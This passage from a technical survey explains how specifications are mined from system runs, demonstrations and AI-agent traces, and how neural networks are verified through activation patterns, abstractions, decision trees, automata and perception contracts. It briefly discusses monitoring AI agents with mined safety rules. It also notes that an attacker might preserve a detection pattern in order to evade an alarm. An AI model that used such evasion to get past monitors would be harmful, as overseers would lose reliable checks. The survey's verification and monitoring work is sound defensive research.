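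Mining can also expose a fault directly. Jin and colleagues applied it to an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply, with more than 4,000 blocks. The template required the pressure to stay within some margin of its target after some time t. After four rounds, the fitted t was almost at the end of the simulation and the error was still larger than the designers allowed. The search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and the cause was a wrong value in a lookup table.

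In this case people already knew that the pressure should settle. In general, a mined formula describes what the system does, and someone has to decide whether that is what it should do. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* therefore calls such formulas "de facto" specifications, which an engineer then refines into requirements.

### Learning from demonstrations

Sometimes the recorded behaviour comes from a person deliberately showing how to do a task. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot is given the rules that it must reach a yellow tile to recharge and must never touch a red one, which is lava. It isn't given the rule that after stepping in water (blue) it must visit a drying tile (brown) before it recharges. It has to infer this rule from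 five demonstrations by a human operator.

The method compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a candidate rule with how often random moves would. Let p be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and q the probability that a robot moving at random satisfies it. If p is at least q, the score is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and otherwise it is zero. This measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were acting at random.

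If all the demonstrations satisfy the rule, the second term is zero and the score is ln(1/q). The rule "anything is allowed" has q = 1 and scores 0. A rule that random moves satisfy 50% of the time scores 0.69, and one that they satisfy 1% of the time scores 4.61. A rule can still score well if the demonstrator makes mistakes. If only four of the five demonstrations satisfy the 1% rule, it scores 3.19, still well above the 0.69 that the 50% rule scores when all five satisfy it.

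Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues generated 930 candidates, each of which adds one rule about colours and their order to the known task. Estimating q is the slow part. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the looser one. It estimated q for only 172 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and chose the intended rule about drying off.

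The result depended heavily on the list of candidates. The list included the right answer, and the robot could already recognise water and lava. The list also left out rules such as "Follow one of these five paths exactly", which would have scored extremely high because random moves almost never follow those paths, but would have been useless on any other grid. A follow-up, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), removes the need for a fixed list. Its algorithm alternates between guessing examples of right and wrong behaviour that would make the demonstrations more likely and finding automata that fit those guesses. The paper reports that the algorithm efficiently identifies a task from only one or two demonstrations.

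The more common approach is to learn a reward function, which typically gives each state a number, and have the robot maximise its total reward. Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned such a function for the task of recharging without touching lava, multiplying the value of a reward by 0.69 for each step of delay. The robot avoided the lava on the original grid, but went straight through it with the same reward function after they removed one charging tile.

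Suppose recharging earns 10 points, touching lava loses 3, and the robot can reach a charger in four steps if it crosses lava at the second step. The lava route is worth 10 × 0.69⁴ − 3 × 0.69², or about 0.84. A safe route of five steps is worth 1.56, so the robot takes it. But if the nearest safe charger is ten steps away, the safe route is worth only 0.24, and the robot goes through the lava. A specification doesn't allow this trade-off, because every path that touches lava fails. Unlike a reward that depends only on the current tile, a specification can also refer to the past, as the drying rule does.

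Specifications are also easier to combine than reward functions. Joining two specifications with "and" requires the robot to satisfy both, while the effect of adding two reward functions depends on their relative sizes. But a pass/fail specification can't directly express "as fast as possible". The lava example shows that one learned reward function failed after a small change, but it doesn't show how often this happens in realistic tasks.

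### Rules proposed by language models

Language models can draft formal rules from text that people have already written. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that does this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. For each recorded run, a language model reads the agent's instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and turns them into rules that a program or another model can check. For example, a rule might require a customer-service agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an account. AgentPex prompts the model to extract only rules that the text states directly, and to return an empty set if it finds none. The agent's own mistakes therefore don't become part of the specification, although the language model may still misread the text.

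*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026) tests how well language models can write more intricate rules. It runs the generated specifications and handwritten ones on recorded data and compares the results using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported events that are correct) with recall (the share of correct events that the rules report) and has a maximum of 1. With Claude, the method scored 1 in four applications and almost 1 in a fifth. With GPT, it scored 1 in a sixth application. These scores measure only agreement with the handwritten rules on the available data. Two specifications can agree on every recorded event and still differ on one that nobody recorded, and if the handwritten rules are wrong about a recorded event, a generated specification that scores 1 makes the same error.

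### Rules mined from AI agents

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) return to the 2002 approach and learn automata from the runs of AI agents. They first reduce each message to an activity such as "search", "edit" or "execute". The automaton has a starting state and one state for each activity, with an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever followed the first. They drop most arrows that occurred only once. On 12 public datasets, this gave automata with 7 to 43 states, which could follow almost every step of runs that were not used to learn them.

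The automata do impose some order. On the datasets where Cho and colleagues tested this, the automata rejected every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9 percent of real runs with the steps shuffled. But each state records only the latest activity. Suppose some runs go "verify identity, look up account, change account" and others go "greet customer, look up account, answer question". The automaton also accepts "greet customer, look up account, change account", because each pair of consecutive activities appears in a recorded run. It would therefore miss the lack of verification, which is the violation that AgentPex's rule describes.

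The automata learn from both failed and successful runs, so a run that fits may still be a failure. To predict failures, Cho and colleagues add information about which runs failed and how the agents behaved in each state. On the dataset with the best result, a failing run had a 0.94 chance of ranking above a successful one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The ranking can help decide which runs a person should look at, but it doesn't specify correct behaviour.

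Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, use labels from the beginning. They start with safety rules that experts wrote for an agent and with traces that people marked safe or unsafe. A rule might block every command that deletes files, including harmless temporary ones. AutoSpec collects the safe traces that the rules flag and the unsafe ones that they miss, and looks for conditions that distinguish them. It might then propose:

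block if the command is destructive and the file is not temporary.

It keeps the proposed change that scores best on the labelled traces, if that change improves on the current rules, and repeats the process. On 291 traces from agents that run code and agents that act in physical settings, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 within four or five rounds. Ma and colleagues call the step that accepts or rejects a change "verification", but it only measures performance on examples and doesn't prove anything about other runs. They report that the rules also work in unseen scenarios. The rules are easy to read because they combine conditions from a library of 16 to 24 per domain, but they can't capture a danger that depends on a condition missing from the library.

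### Rules and coincidences

If a miner sees only correct runs, many different rules will fit them. Suppose the recorded programs accept one, two or three connections before closing their socket. These runs fit both "any number of connections" and "at most three". Collecting more runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a run with four connections would rule out "at most three" but not "at most four". Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by E Mark Gold showing that no algorithm that sees only correct examples is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right automaton, whatever the true rule is, even if the examples never run out.

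Demonstrations have the same weakness. In *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (2020), a person shows a robot how to return a pepper shaker to its place on a table while keeping away from fragile objects. If every fragile object on the table happened to be tall, "keep away from tall objects" would fit the demonstrations equally well. A robot that learned this rule would avoid a tall metal flask but might knock over a glass saucer. The paper describes its learned specifications as "observed regularities in the human behavior", and these regularities can come from a rule, a habit or the way the table happened to be set.

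Template mining chooses the tightest rule that fits the recorded runs, but this choice is arbitrary. If all the runs took place on dry roads, a minimum distance of 9.2 metres may be due to good grip rather than to the controller.

If the recorded system is faulty, its faults can be learned as specifications. For example, if a pedestrian detector regularly misses people at dusk, a miner may infer from its logs that the detector reports nobody when the light is poor. An improved detector would then violate this rule. The transmission's mined minimum of 0.0586 seconds in second gear similarly turns a possible source of jerky driving into a "requirement".

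Miners often remove rare behaviour because it may be an error, but this works only if faults are much rarer than correct behaviour. Five of the 16 X11 programs broke the rule, and with so few programs to learn from, that was enough to prevent the miner from finding it. Filtering can also remove rare but essential behaviour. An emergency stop might occur once in thousands of runs, and a rule mined without it would classify the next emergency stop as abnormal.

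### Labels, questions and held-out runs

Negative examples, which are runs someone has marked as wrong, remove some of the ambiguity. Marking a run with four connections as wrong, for example, rules out the specification "any number of connections". The labels in AutoSpec serve this purpose. Simulation alone can't supply such labels. A simulated run with a minimum distance of 9.2 metres disproves the claim that the system always keeps at least 9.8 metres, but someone still has to decide whether 9.2 is too close.

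Labels are also imprecise. Ma and colleagues label whole traces, because a reviewer may see that a session ended badly without knowing which action caused it. Users who approve an agent's actions in a hurry may also mark unsafe ones as safe, and the miner would learn from these incorrect labels.

A miner can work with fewer labels if people label the runs on which its remaining candidates give different verdicts. For the pepper shaker, the question could be whether the robot may pass close to the metal flask, which most people can answer even if they would struggle to write the rule. The X11 experiment used an expert in a similar way, and the work became easier as the automaton improved. After the initial trace, five of the first six traces that the expert accepted did not fit the existing automaton, compared with one of the next four. But an expert who already knows the rule from a manual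 has an easier job than someone who must decide what a car should do in an unfamiliar situation.

Checking a learned rule against held-out runs requires no expert. This exposes rules that fitted the original runs by chance, but not rules that rest on a coincidence the new runs share. If both sets of runs took place on dry roads, or came from the same faulty detector, the wrong rule will pass.

For a small network with meaningful inputs, a verifier can check a mined condition on inputs and outputs for every permitted input. A counterexample gives the engineer a specific case to judge. For instance, a counterexample to ACAS Xu's second property led researchers to conclude that the specification was wrong. If there is no counterexample, the mined rule is true of the network, but people still have to decide whether the network should follow it.

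## How are specifications extracted from a trained network?

Recorded runs show what a network did on the inputs it received, but its weights determine its output for every input. Researchers have therefore also looked for specifications inside the network. They usually fix an output condition, such as "the label is 1", and search for an input condition that guarantees it. Such input conditions would be especially useful for images, because nobody can write them in terms of pixels.

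### Activation patterns

An activation pattern lists some ReLU units that must be on and others that must be off, and leaves the rest free. In the network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off" holds exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂. Every pattern defines a region of inputs in this way, even if nobody could describe the region in words. Patterns are also convenient for verifiers, because a unit with a fixed state needs no case split.

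Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used such patterns as input conditions. In their introductory example, the first layer of a small network computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The second layer computes ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and ReLU(0.1b − 0.5a), and the network chooses class 1 if the first of these is larger. When a is on and b is off, the two values are 0.5a and 0, so class 1 always wins. This gives a rule about the inputs:

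if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then the class is 1.

The rule needs the condition on b. At (4, 3), a is 1 and b is 7, so the second layer returns 0 and 0.2, and the network outputs class 2.

Gopinath and colleagues found rules automatically in two ways. One starts from a single input and records the state of every unit as a condition. It then drops as many of these conditions as it can, using a verifier to check each time that the output condition still holds. The resulting region has flat sides and is easy to describe, but often contains few inputs besides the original.

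The other method records the states of one layer's units for many inputs, then learns a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from questions such as "Is unit 7 on?" If all the recorded inputs that follow a path through the tree get the same answer, that path becomes a candidate rule. The verifier then checks whether the rule also holds for unrecorded inputs.

### Rules from an aircraft network

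Gopinath and colleagues applied the decision-tree method to one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. The method produced 25 candidate rules in about four and a half minutes. The rule they studied most closely concerns the fifth of six hidden layers and predicts "clear of conflict". It matched 109,417 recorded inputs, but the verifier could prove it only after two rounds of tightening. The version they used in later proofs constrains 48 of the layer's 50 units, so it covers a smaller region than the rule the tree suggested.

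From this pattern they also derived 3,600 rules about the network's inputs, and the verifier proved all of them in about a minute each. To make such rules readable, they fitted a box inside each region. In one box, the advisory is "clear of conflict" if the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, its angle is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, and the drone's speed is between 414.3 and 506.86. But this box covers only intruders with a heading of −2.83 and a speed of exactly 300. Some of the published boxes may lack a proof, because the researchers also fitted boxes to patterns that the verifier couldn't settle within 12 hours.

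### One pattern for each digit

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a single pattern of unit states that describes a whole class of images. Their network classifies MNIST's handwritten digits and has four layers of 256 units. For each digit, they ran the network on the training images with that label and included a unit in the pattern if its state was the same for nearly all of them. The table gives their total results for the 10,000 test images.

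| Agreement required for each unit | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

Lowering the required agreement makes the pattern stricter, because more units qualify for it. At 99 percent, about a fifth of the images already fail to follow their own digit's pattern, because an image has to match hundreds of units and the exceptions allowed for each unit add up.

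For the digit 1 at the 99 percent level, the verifier Marabou proved that the network never gives another label to any image in the input space that follows the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84 percent) follow it. Robustness proofs around the training images cover none of these test images. Those proofs limit how much any single pixel can change, but a slightly different pen stroke can turn a pixel from black to white. The closest two images of the same digit were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest distance used in the 2021 verification competition.

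The comparison slightly understates what robustness proofs can do, since a verifier can also use a neighbourhood around the new image itself. This requires a separate proof for each image, whereas checking a pattern takes one run of the network.

Geng and colleagues also combined the two kinds of condition, covering only images that are close to a given image and follow the pattern. They tested this on seven MNIST images with known counterexamples. With the 99 percent pattern added, all seven passed at a distance of 0.05 and six passed at 0.3. The network still misclassifies the old counterexamples, but the specification excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. A deployed system therefore benefits only if it checks every input for the pattern and treats the answer as unreliable when the pattern is absent.

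### Dropping unnecessary units

A pattern covers more inputs if it constrains fewer units. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a search for patterns in which every constraint is needed for the proof. It illustrates the gain in coverage on ACAS Xu, using the region of head-on encounters where the advisory is "weak left".

| Specification | Share of the region covered |
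|---|---|
| Robustness neighbourhoods of three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern without unnecessary units | 32.43% |

The final pattern covers almost eight times as much as the robustness neighbourhoods but leaves two thirds of the region without a guarantee.

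The most thorough method tries to drop each unit in turn and restores it if the proof fails, which takes one call to the verifier per unit. A faster method drops random groups of units. A third begins with adversarial images, which are slightly altered pictures that the network misclassifies. If a unit has the same state in such an image as in the pattern, it can't be the one that excludes the image. The method keeps only the units that differ for at least one adversarial image, and leaves the verifier until the end. For the digit 0, the results were:

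| Method | Units in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Drop units one by one | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Drop random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Start from adversarial images | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The one-by-one method also kept a unit whenever the verifier timed out after five minutes, so a faster verifier might shrink the patterns further. Geng and colleagues estimate that the smallest pattern for 0 covers a region about 10⁸ times as large as the original pattern's. The estimate comes from a rough method that fits a box to each region, and it doesn't compare either pattern with a robustness neighbourhood.

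### Working backwards from the output

In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019), Dathathri, Gao and Richard Murray started from an output instead of example inputs. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, they wanted to answer questions such as "What makes the cart go left?"

The exact set of inputs that lead to a chosen output can have exponentially many pieces, so researchers compute two simpler regions instead. The outer region contains every input that leads to the output, and possibly some others. The inner region contains only inputs that lead to it, but may miss some. A dangerous output can't occur if the system's operating range doesn't overlap the outer region. A required output is guaranteed if the operating range lies within the inner region.

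The method moves backwards through the network one layer at a time, using a technique from logic called Craig interpolation. Given two conditions A and B that can't both be true, an interpolant is a condition that follows from A and contradicts B. To find the outer region, the algorithm uses A to describe the values that lead to the chosen output, and B to list the values from some sample inputs that lead to a different output. It then looks for an interpolant made of only a few linear inequalities.

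For example, the small network computes y = |x₁ − x₂|, and the output condition is y ≥ 0.5. The sample input (0.6, 0.4) gives y = 0.2, so it belongs in B. The condition |x₁ − x₂| > 0.3 is a valid outer region because it holds for every input with y ≥ 0.5 and excludes the sample. If the rest of the system guarantees that the two inputs never differ by more than 0.3, then no input falls in this region, so y never reaches 0.5.

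Dathathri and colleagues tested the regions on a network with four layers of 16 units that classifies points in a square. For each of 50 points, they checked whether the network's classification could change within a distance of 0.5. Using the two regions, they settled 49 of the 50 cases in a total of 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to compute the regions.

For the cart, each region took less than five minutes to compute. Each outer region consisted of just two linear inequalities joined by "or", and a controller based on these rules achieved a perfect score, as the network had. This shows that the rules balance the pole, but they may still disagree with the network in some states. The method's running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of units in each layer, so it is impractical for image classifiers with hundreds of units per layer.

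### Verdict boundaries

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use mining for a different purpose, to speed up branch and bound. Each subproblem in that search corresponds to an activation pattern within the permitted inputs. As the verifier fixes more units along one path, the subproblems' scores usually rise, and the verdict boundary is where they become positive.

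An ordinary search checks every subproblem on the way to the boundary. Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, estimates the boundary's position from earlier scores and jumps there. Suppose the score is −2 at the start and −1.2 after the verifier has fixed two units. At that rate it will reach zero after five units, so BMiner tries five next. On 500 problems with five image classifiers, BMiner's average time was 17 to 29 percent lower than α,β-CROWN's, depending on the network, although some problems took up to 17 percent longer. The patterns at the boundary are proved rules, but BMiner chooses them to finish one proof quickly, and they aren't candidates for a specification.

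### A correct rule about a wrong answer

Gopinath and colleagues found a handwritten 1 that their network labels as a 2. They extracted a pattern from this image and fitted a box to the pattern, and they could then draw many more images with the same wrong label from the box. The rule "images in this box get the label 2" describes the network correctly, but using it as a specification would treat the mistake as correct behavior, as would using a rule mined from a faulty detector's logs.

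This is the main objection to extracting specifications from a model, and proving the rule doesn't address it. Geng and colleagues call their pattern for the digit 1 "a candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1", but the proof only establishes that the network outputs "1" whenever the pattern occurs. Running the network on an image to check for the pattern already gives the output for that image. The proof adds that the output is the same for all other images with that pattern, but it doesn't establish that any of them shows a 1.

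People's labels provide the evidence that the patterns match real digits. At the 99 percent level, 7,839 test images follow some digit's pattern, and only 24 of them (0.3 percent) have a different label. This result comes from held-out data and applies only to images like those in MNIST. The proved region also contains an enormous number of images unlike any in the collection, many of which probably look like static. A larger region is therefore not necessarily a better definition of a digit, and the share of test images it covers is more informative than its volume.

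Labels can also be wrong. In one example from Geng and colleagues, an image labelled 7 follows the proved pattern for 1, although their counts list no such image at the 99 percent level. They may be right to treat this as a flaw in the data, but neither the pattern nor the proof can show which digit the writer meant.

A pattern also becomes meaningless as a specification if developers retrain the network from scratch, because unit 7 in the new network has no particular connection to unit 7 in the old one. Developers can still check a rule about distances and speeds on the new network.

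### Uses that survive the objection

An extracted rule doesn't need to describe correct behaviour if it is only an intermediate step in a proof. Suppose people have written an input condition A and an output condition B. If A guarantees the rule's pattern and the pattern guarantees B, then A guarantees B. The verifier can prove the first claim on the early layers and the second on the later ones, and a badly chosen pattern only makes the proof fail. Gopinath and colleagues used this method to cut the proof time for one ACAS Xu property from 31 minutes to 7. They settled a second property, which had timed out after 12 hours, by splitting it into many parallel checks, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes. The total computing time may have been much greater, so the second result is weaker evidence of a saving.

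People can also learn from reviewing the rules. Under one ACAS Xu rule, the advisory is "clear of conflict" for an intruder at a certain distance, angle and heading, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them. For the misread 1, developers can look at other images from the same box to understand the error, and add them to the training data with the right label. The study gives examples of such reviews but doesn't measure how many rules the experts rejected or how much time they needed, so it doesn't show whether reviewing thousands of rules is practical.

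Patterns may help detect unfamiliar inputs while a network is running. Geng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lukina and colleagues that used patterns to recognise images from classes absent from the training data. Geng and colleagues also tried a related use on VGG-19, an image classifier too large for them to verify. They estimated patterns for five classes and chose correctly classified images that followed the pattern. They then used each of two standard attacks to make 100 misclassified variants of each image, and none of the variants followed the pattern.

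This result gives only limited support for using the patterns as a defence. Each pattern covered only about 40 percent of its class's training images, so an alarm that flags images outside the pattern would also flag most ordinary images. The attacks were designed only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the alarm could try to preserve the pattern too, and without a proof, we can't rule out that this would work.

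Gopinath and colleagues also used patterns to save computation. When an image matched a reliable pattern in an early layer of a digit classifier, the program returned the predicted label without running the remaining layers. This made the classifier 22 percent faster and lowered its accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 percent. They chose these patterns by testing them on 5,000 images, not by proof.

Developers could also use rules about meaningful inputs to compare versions of a model. They could prove the rules for the old network and check them on the new one, and each counterexample would be a case where the behaviour had changed, for better or worse. Neither Gopinath and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues tested this. For two small networks, a direct proof that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount, as in the CAISAR example, would be more complete, because extracted rules leave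 unchecked any inputs they don't cover.

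## How can a network be replaced by a simpler model in a proof?

An abstraction is a simpler model that replaces a network in a proof. It is sound if it allows every output the network can produce, even if it also allows others. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and an engineer replaces it with the rule that the estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance. If the braking controller is safe for every estimate the rule allows, and the network's estimates always satisfy the rule, then the controller is also safe with the network.

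A looser abstraction is easier to justify but lets us prove less. The rule "the estimate may be any number" is sound for every network, but nobody could use it to prove a controller safe. At the other extreme, using the network as its own model is perfectly accurate but makes the proof no easier.

If an abstraction is unsound, a proof that uses it doesn't carry over to the network, because the network may do something that the abstraction leaves out. If the analysis finds a violation, engineers can still replay it on the real network. If it finds none, they know that the behaviour the abstraction allows would be good enough, and they can measure how often the network departs from it.

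### Merging units

One kind of abstraction is a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output y satisfies y ≤ c for every permitted input, so does the original's. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes how to build such a network by merging units.

For example, suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the network computes

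y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂).

For each input, the merged unit takes the larger of the two original weights, which is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the original outgoing weights, here 2, so the new output is 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Because the inputs are never negative, a larger weight can only increase a unit's value, so the new output is always at least as high as the old one. The new output never exceeds 2, which proves that y ≤ 2.5 using one unit instead of two.

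Merging works badly for units with very different weights. In the network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the larger weight is 1 for both inputs, so the merged network computes 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1) it returns 4, while the original returns 0. A verifier checking y ≤ 1.5 will report this input as a counterexample, but running the original network on it shows that the counterexample is false. The method then splits a merged unit and tries again, but here the split restores the original network, so merging has saved no work.

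In a deeper network, raising a unit's value may lower the output. For such units, the method takes the smaller incoming weight instead of the larger. Some units raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so the method first replaces each unit with up to four copies that have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing ones among them. The network still computes the same function, but each copy now affects the output in only one direction. The method can then merge units of the same type in the same layer until each hidden layer has at most four units.

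Each split brings the output closer to the original without going below it. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network returns −6 for the input (3, 1), the merged network returns 6, and after one split the result is 1. If the condition to prove were y ≤ 2, that split would remove the false alarm at this input. In the worst case the method splits every merged neuron and ends up with a network equivalent to the original, so it is as sound and complete as the verifier it uses.

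Elboher and colleagues added merging to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per problem. The median times cover only problems that Marabou solved both with and without merging.

| Problems | Solved without merging | Solved with merging | Median time without | Median time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
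| 900 on local robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

For the two properties, merging reduced a typical proof from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. On a typical robustness problem, merging was hundreds of times faster, but the medians exclude 88 problems that plain Marabou solved and merging did not. Elboher and colleagues had expected cautious merging to work best, since it should cause fewer false alarms, but merging as far as possible was almost always faster. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) describes a later method that can also delete units, and that uses each false alarm to estimate which repair would restore the most accuracy.

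A theorem connects the merged network to the original, so justifying the replacement requires no data. The proof covers every permitted input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Merging only makes an existing verification problem smaller, but it can't supply an input condition for "the picture shows a pedestrian".

### Decision trees that imitate a network

Developers can also replace the network with a different kind of model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a policy, meaning a function that chooses an action in each state. Each node compares one input with a fixed number, so the tree divides the states into boxes that a solver can check quickly.

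The network first plays a game while VIPER records the states it reaches and the actions it chooses. VIPER trains a decision tree on these examples and then lets the tree play. The tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never reached, so VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new tree. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

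VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward. The weight is the expected reward from the network's own choice minus the expected reward from the worst possible action. If these are 100 and 99, the weight is 1, and if they are 100 and 10, it is 90. The tree therefore doesn't have to match the network in states where the choice of action makes little difference. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a tree from an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

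Bastani and colleagues proved the strongest result for a simpler version of Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to stop a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The state consists of five numbers for the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies after each return.

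The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried adding a node that chooses a safer action in this situation and, separately, making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The original network did not make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues point out that they still can't tell whether it makes others, because their proof is about the tree. The proof therefore covers the deployed system only if developers deploy the tree itself. If they deploy the network instead, close agreement between the two in tests is not enough. They would also need to prove that the tree and the network always choose the same action, which could be as hard as verifying the network directly.

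Training the network is useful even if only the tree is deployed, because good trees are hard to train directly. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an existing method for learning trees scored 104.3 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. With a network as its teacher, VIPER scored all 200 with a three-node tree consisting of one question and two possible actions. On the harder task of making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, VIPER's tree imitated the network less accurately. It had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

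A person may not be able to follow a tree that a solver can check. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER grows trees too deep for people to work through by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that the trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. These limitations don't affect the proofs, but they matter to an engineer who wants to repair a tree by hand.

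The proof about a deployed tree depends on the model of how the ball or the cart moves, not on the games VIPER used for training. For the simplified Pong, that model is exact. For the cart, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of its motion and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. The trees also need meaningful inputs, so in Atari Pong a program extracts the positions of the ball and paddle from the screen. A proof about the tree doesn't show that this program is correct.

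### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of internal numbers after each one. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) replaces such a network with an automaton, which is much easier to analyse.

The L* algorithm can learn an automaton from a trained network using two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be answered by running it. The second is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. Answering this exactly is probably intractable, but a rough map that sorts the network's internal states into groups can give an approximate answer.

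When the automaton and the map disagree about a string, Weiss and colleagues run the network on it. If the automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to correct the automaton. If the map is wrong, they split one of its groups. The process ends when the two agree. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has confirmed it. However, agreement doesn't guarantee that the automaton matches the network, since both the automaton and the map may have missed the same behaviour.

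The method works well when the network has learned something simple. In 36 of 54 experiments with small random languages, it recovered exactly the intended language. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise balanced brackets. No automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, because it has a limited number of states. Within 400 seconds, the method produced automata that handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata handled only two or three levels.

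Trying to extract an automaton from a network can reveal the network's faults even when the extraction fails. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their extraction method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds, the best automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, so it couldn't be used in a proof.

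As with trees, a proof about the automaton covers the deployed system only if the automaton runs in place of the network.

### Contracts on perception error

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for a specification over pixels for a car that steers by camera. It replaces the camera and the network together with a simpler model. The network, LaneNet, takes images of 512 by 256 pixels. Together, the camera and network turn the car's true position into an estimate of its heading and its distance from the lane centre. An engineer can state how this estimate should relate to the truth without describing the image.

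Let s be the camera, h the network, x the car's state and e the environment, such as the lighting and road surface. The abstraction M gives a set of permitted estimates for each state and environment. It is sound if

for all x and e: h(s(x, e)) is in M(x, e).

Later work calls such an abstraction a perception contract. To build one, Hsieh and colleagues first run the network in a simulator and, for each region of the state space, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. The formula accounts for any consistent bias. They then calculate how far an estimate can be from the formula's prediction before the controller might do something unsafe.

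A simplified car shows how this works. The lane extends 2 metres on either side of its centre, y is the car's true offset, and z is the network's estimate. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset, so the next offset is y − z/2. Suppose the simulations show that the estimates are typically half a metre too high. The contract is then

|z − (y + 0.5)| ≤ r,

where r is the number to find. The next offset is at most |y|/2 + 0.25 + r/2 in either direction. If the car is in its lane now, this is at most 1.25 + r/2, so the car stays in the lane whenever r is 1.5 or less. The proof covers any number of steps and any network that meets the contract.

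Hsieh and colleagues also insert the contract into the C code for the controller and the car's motion, and check the result with CBMC, a tool for analysing C programs. This catches problems that a proof about the formulas could miss, such as code that computes an angle differently from the formulas.

Showing that the real network meets the contract is difficult. The radius r comes from what the controller can tolerate, not from how the network behaves, so the estimates may fall outside it. Hsieh and colleagues sample states and environments in the simulator and count how many estimates comply, rather than trying to prove that they all do. In favourable conditions more than 90 percent comply, but in other parts of the state space the match is poor.

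They attribute the poor match to a strict requirement that made the proof possible, namely that a measure of the car's tracking error must never grow. In the simplified car without the bias, a similar requirement is that the offset must never increase. The permitted error is then only |y|, so when the car is a centimetre from the centre, the estimate may be wrong by at most a centimetre. No camera network is likely to be that accurate, although a small error near the centre is harmless.

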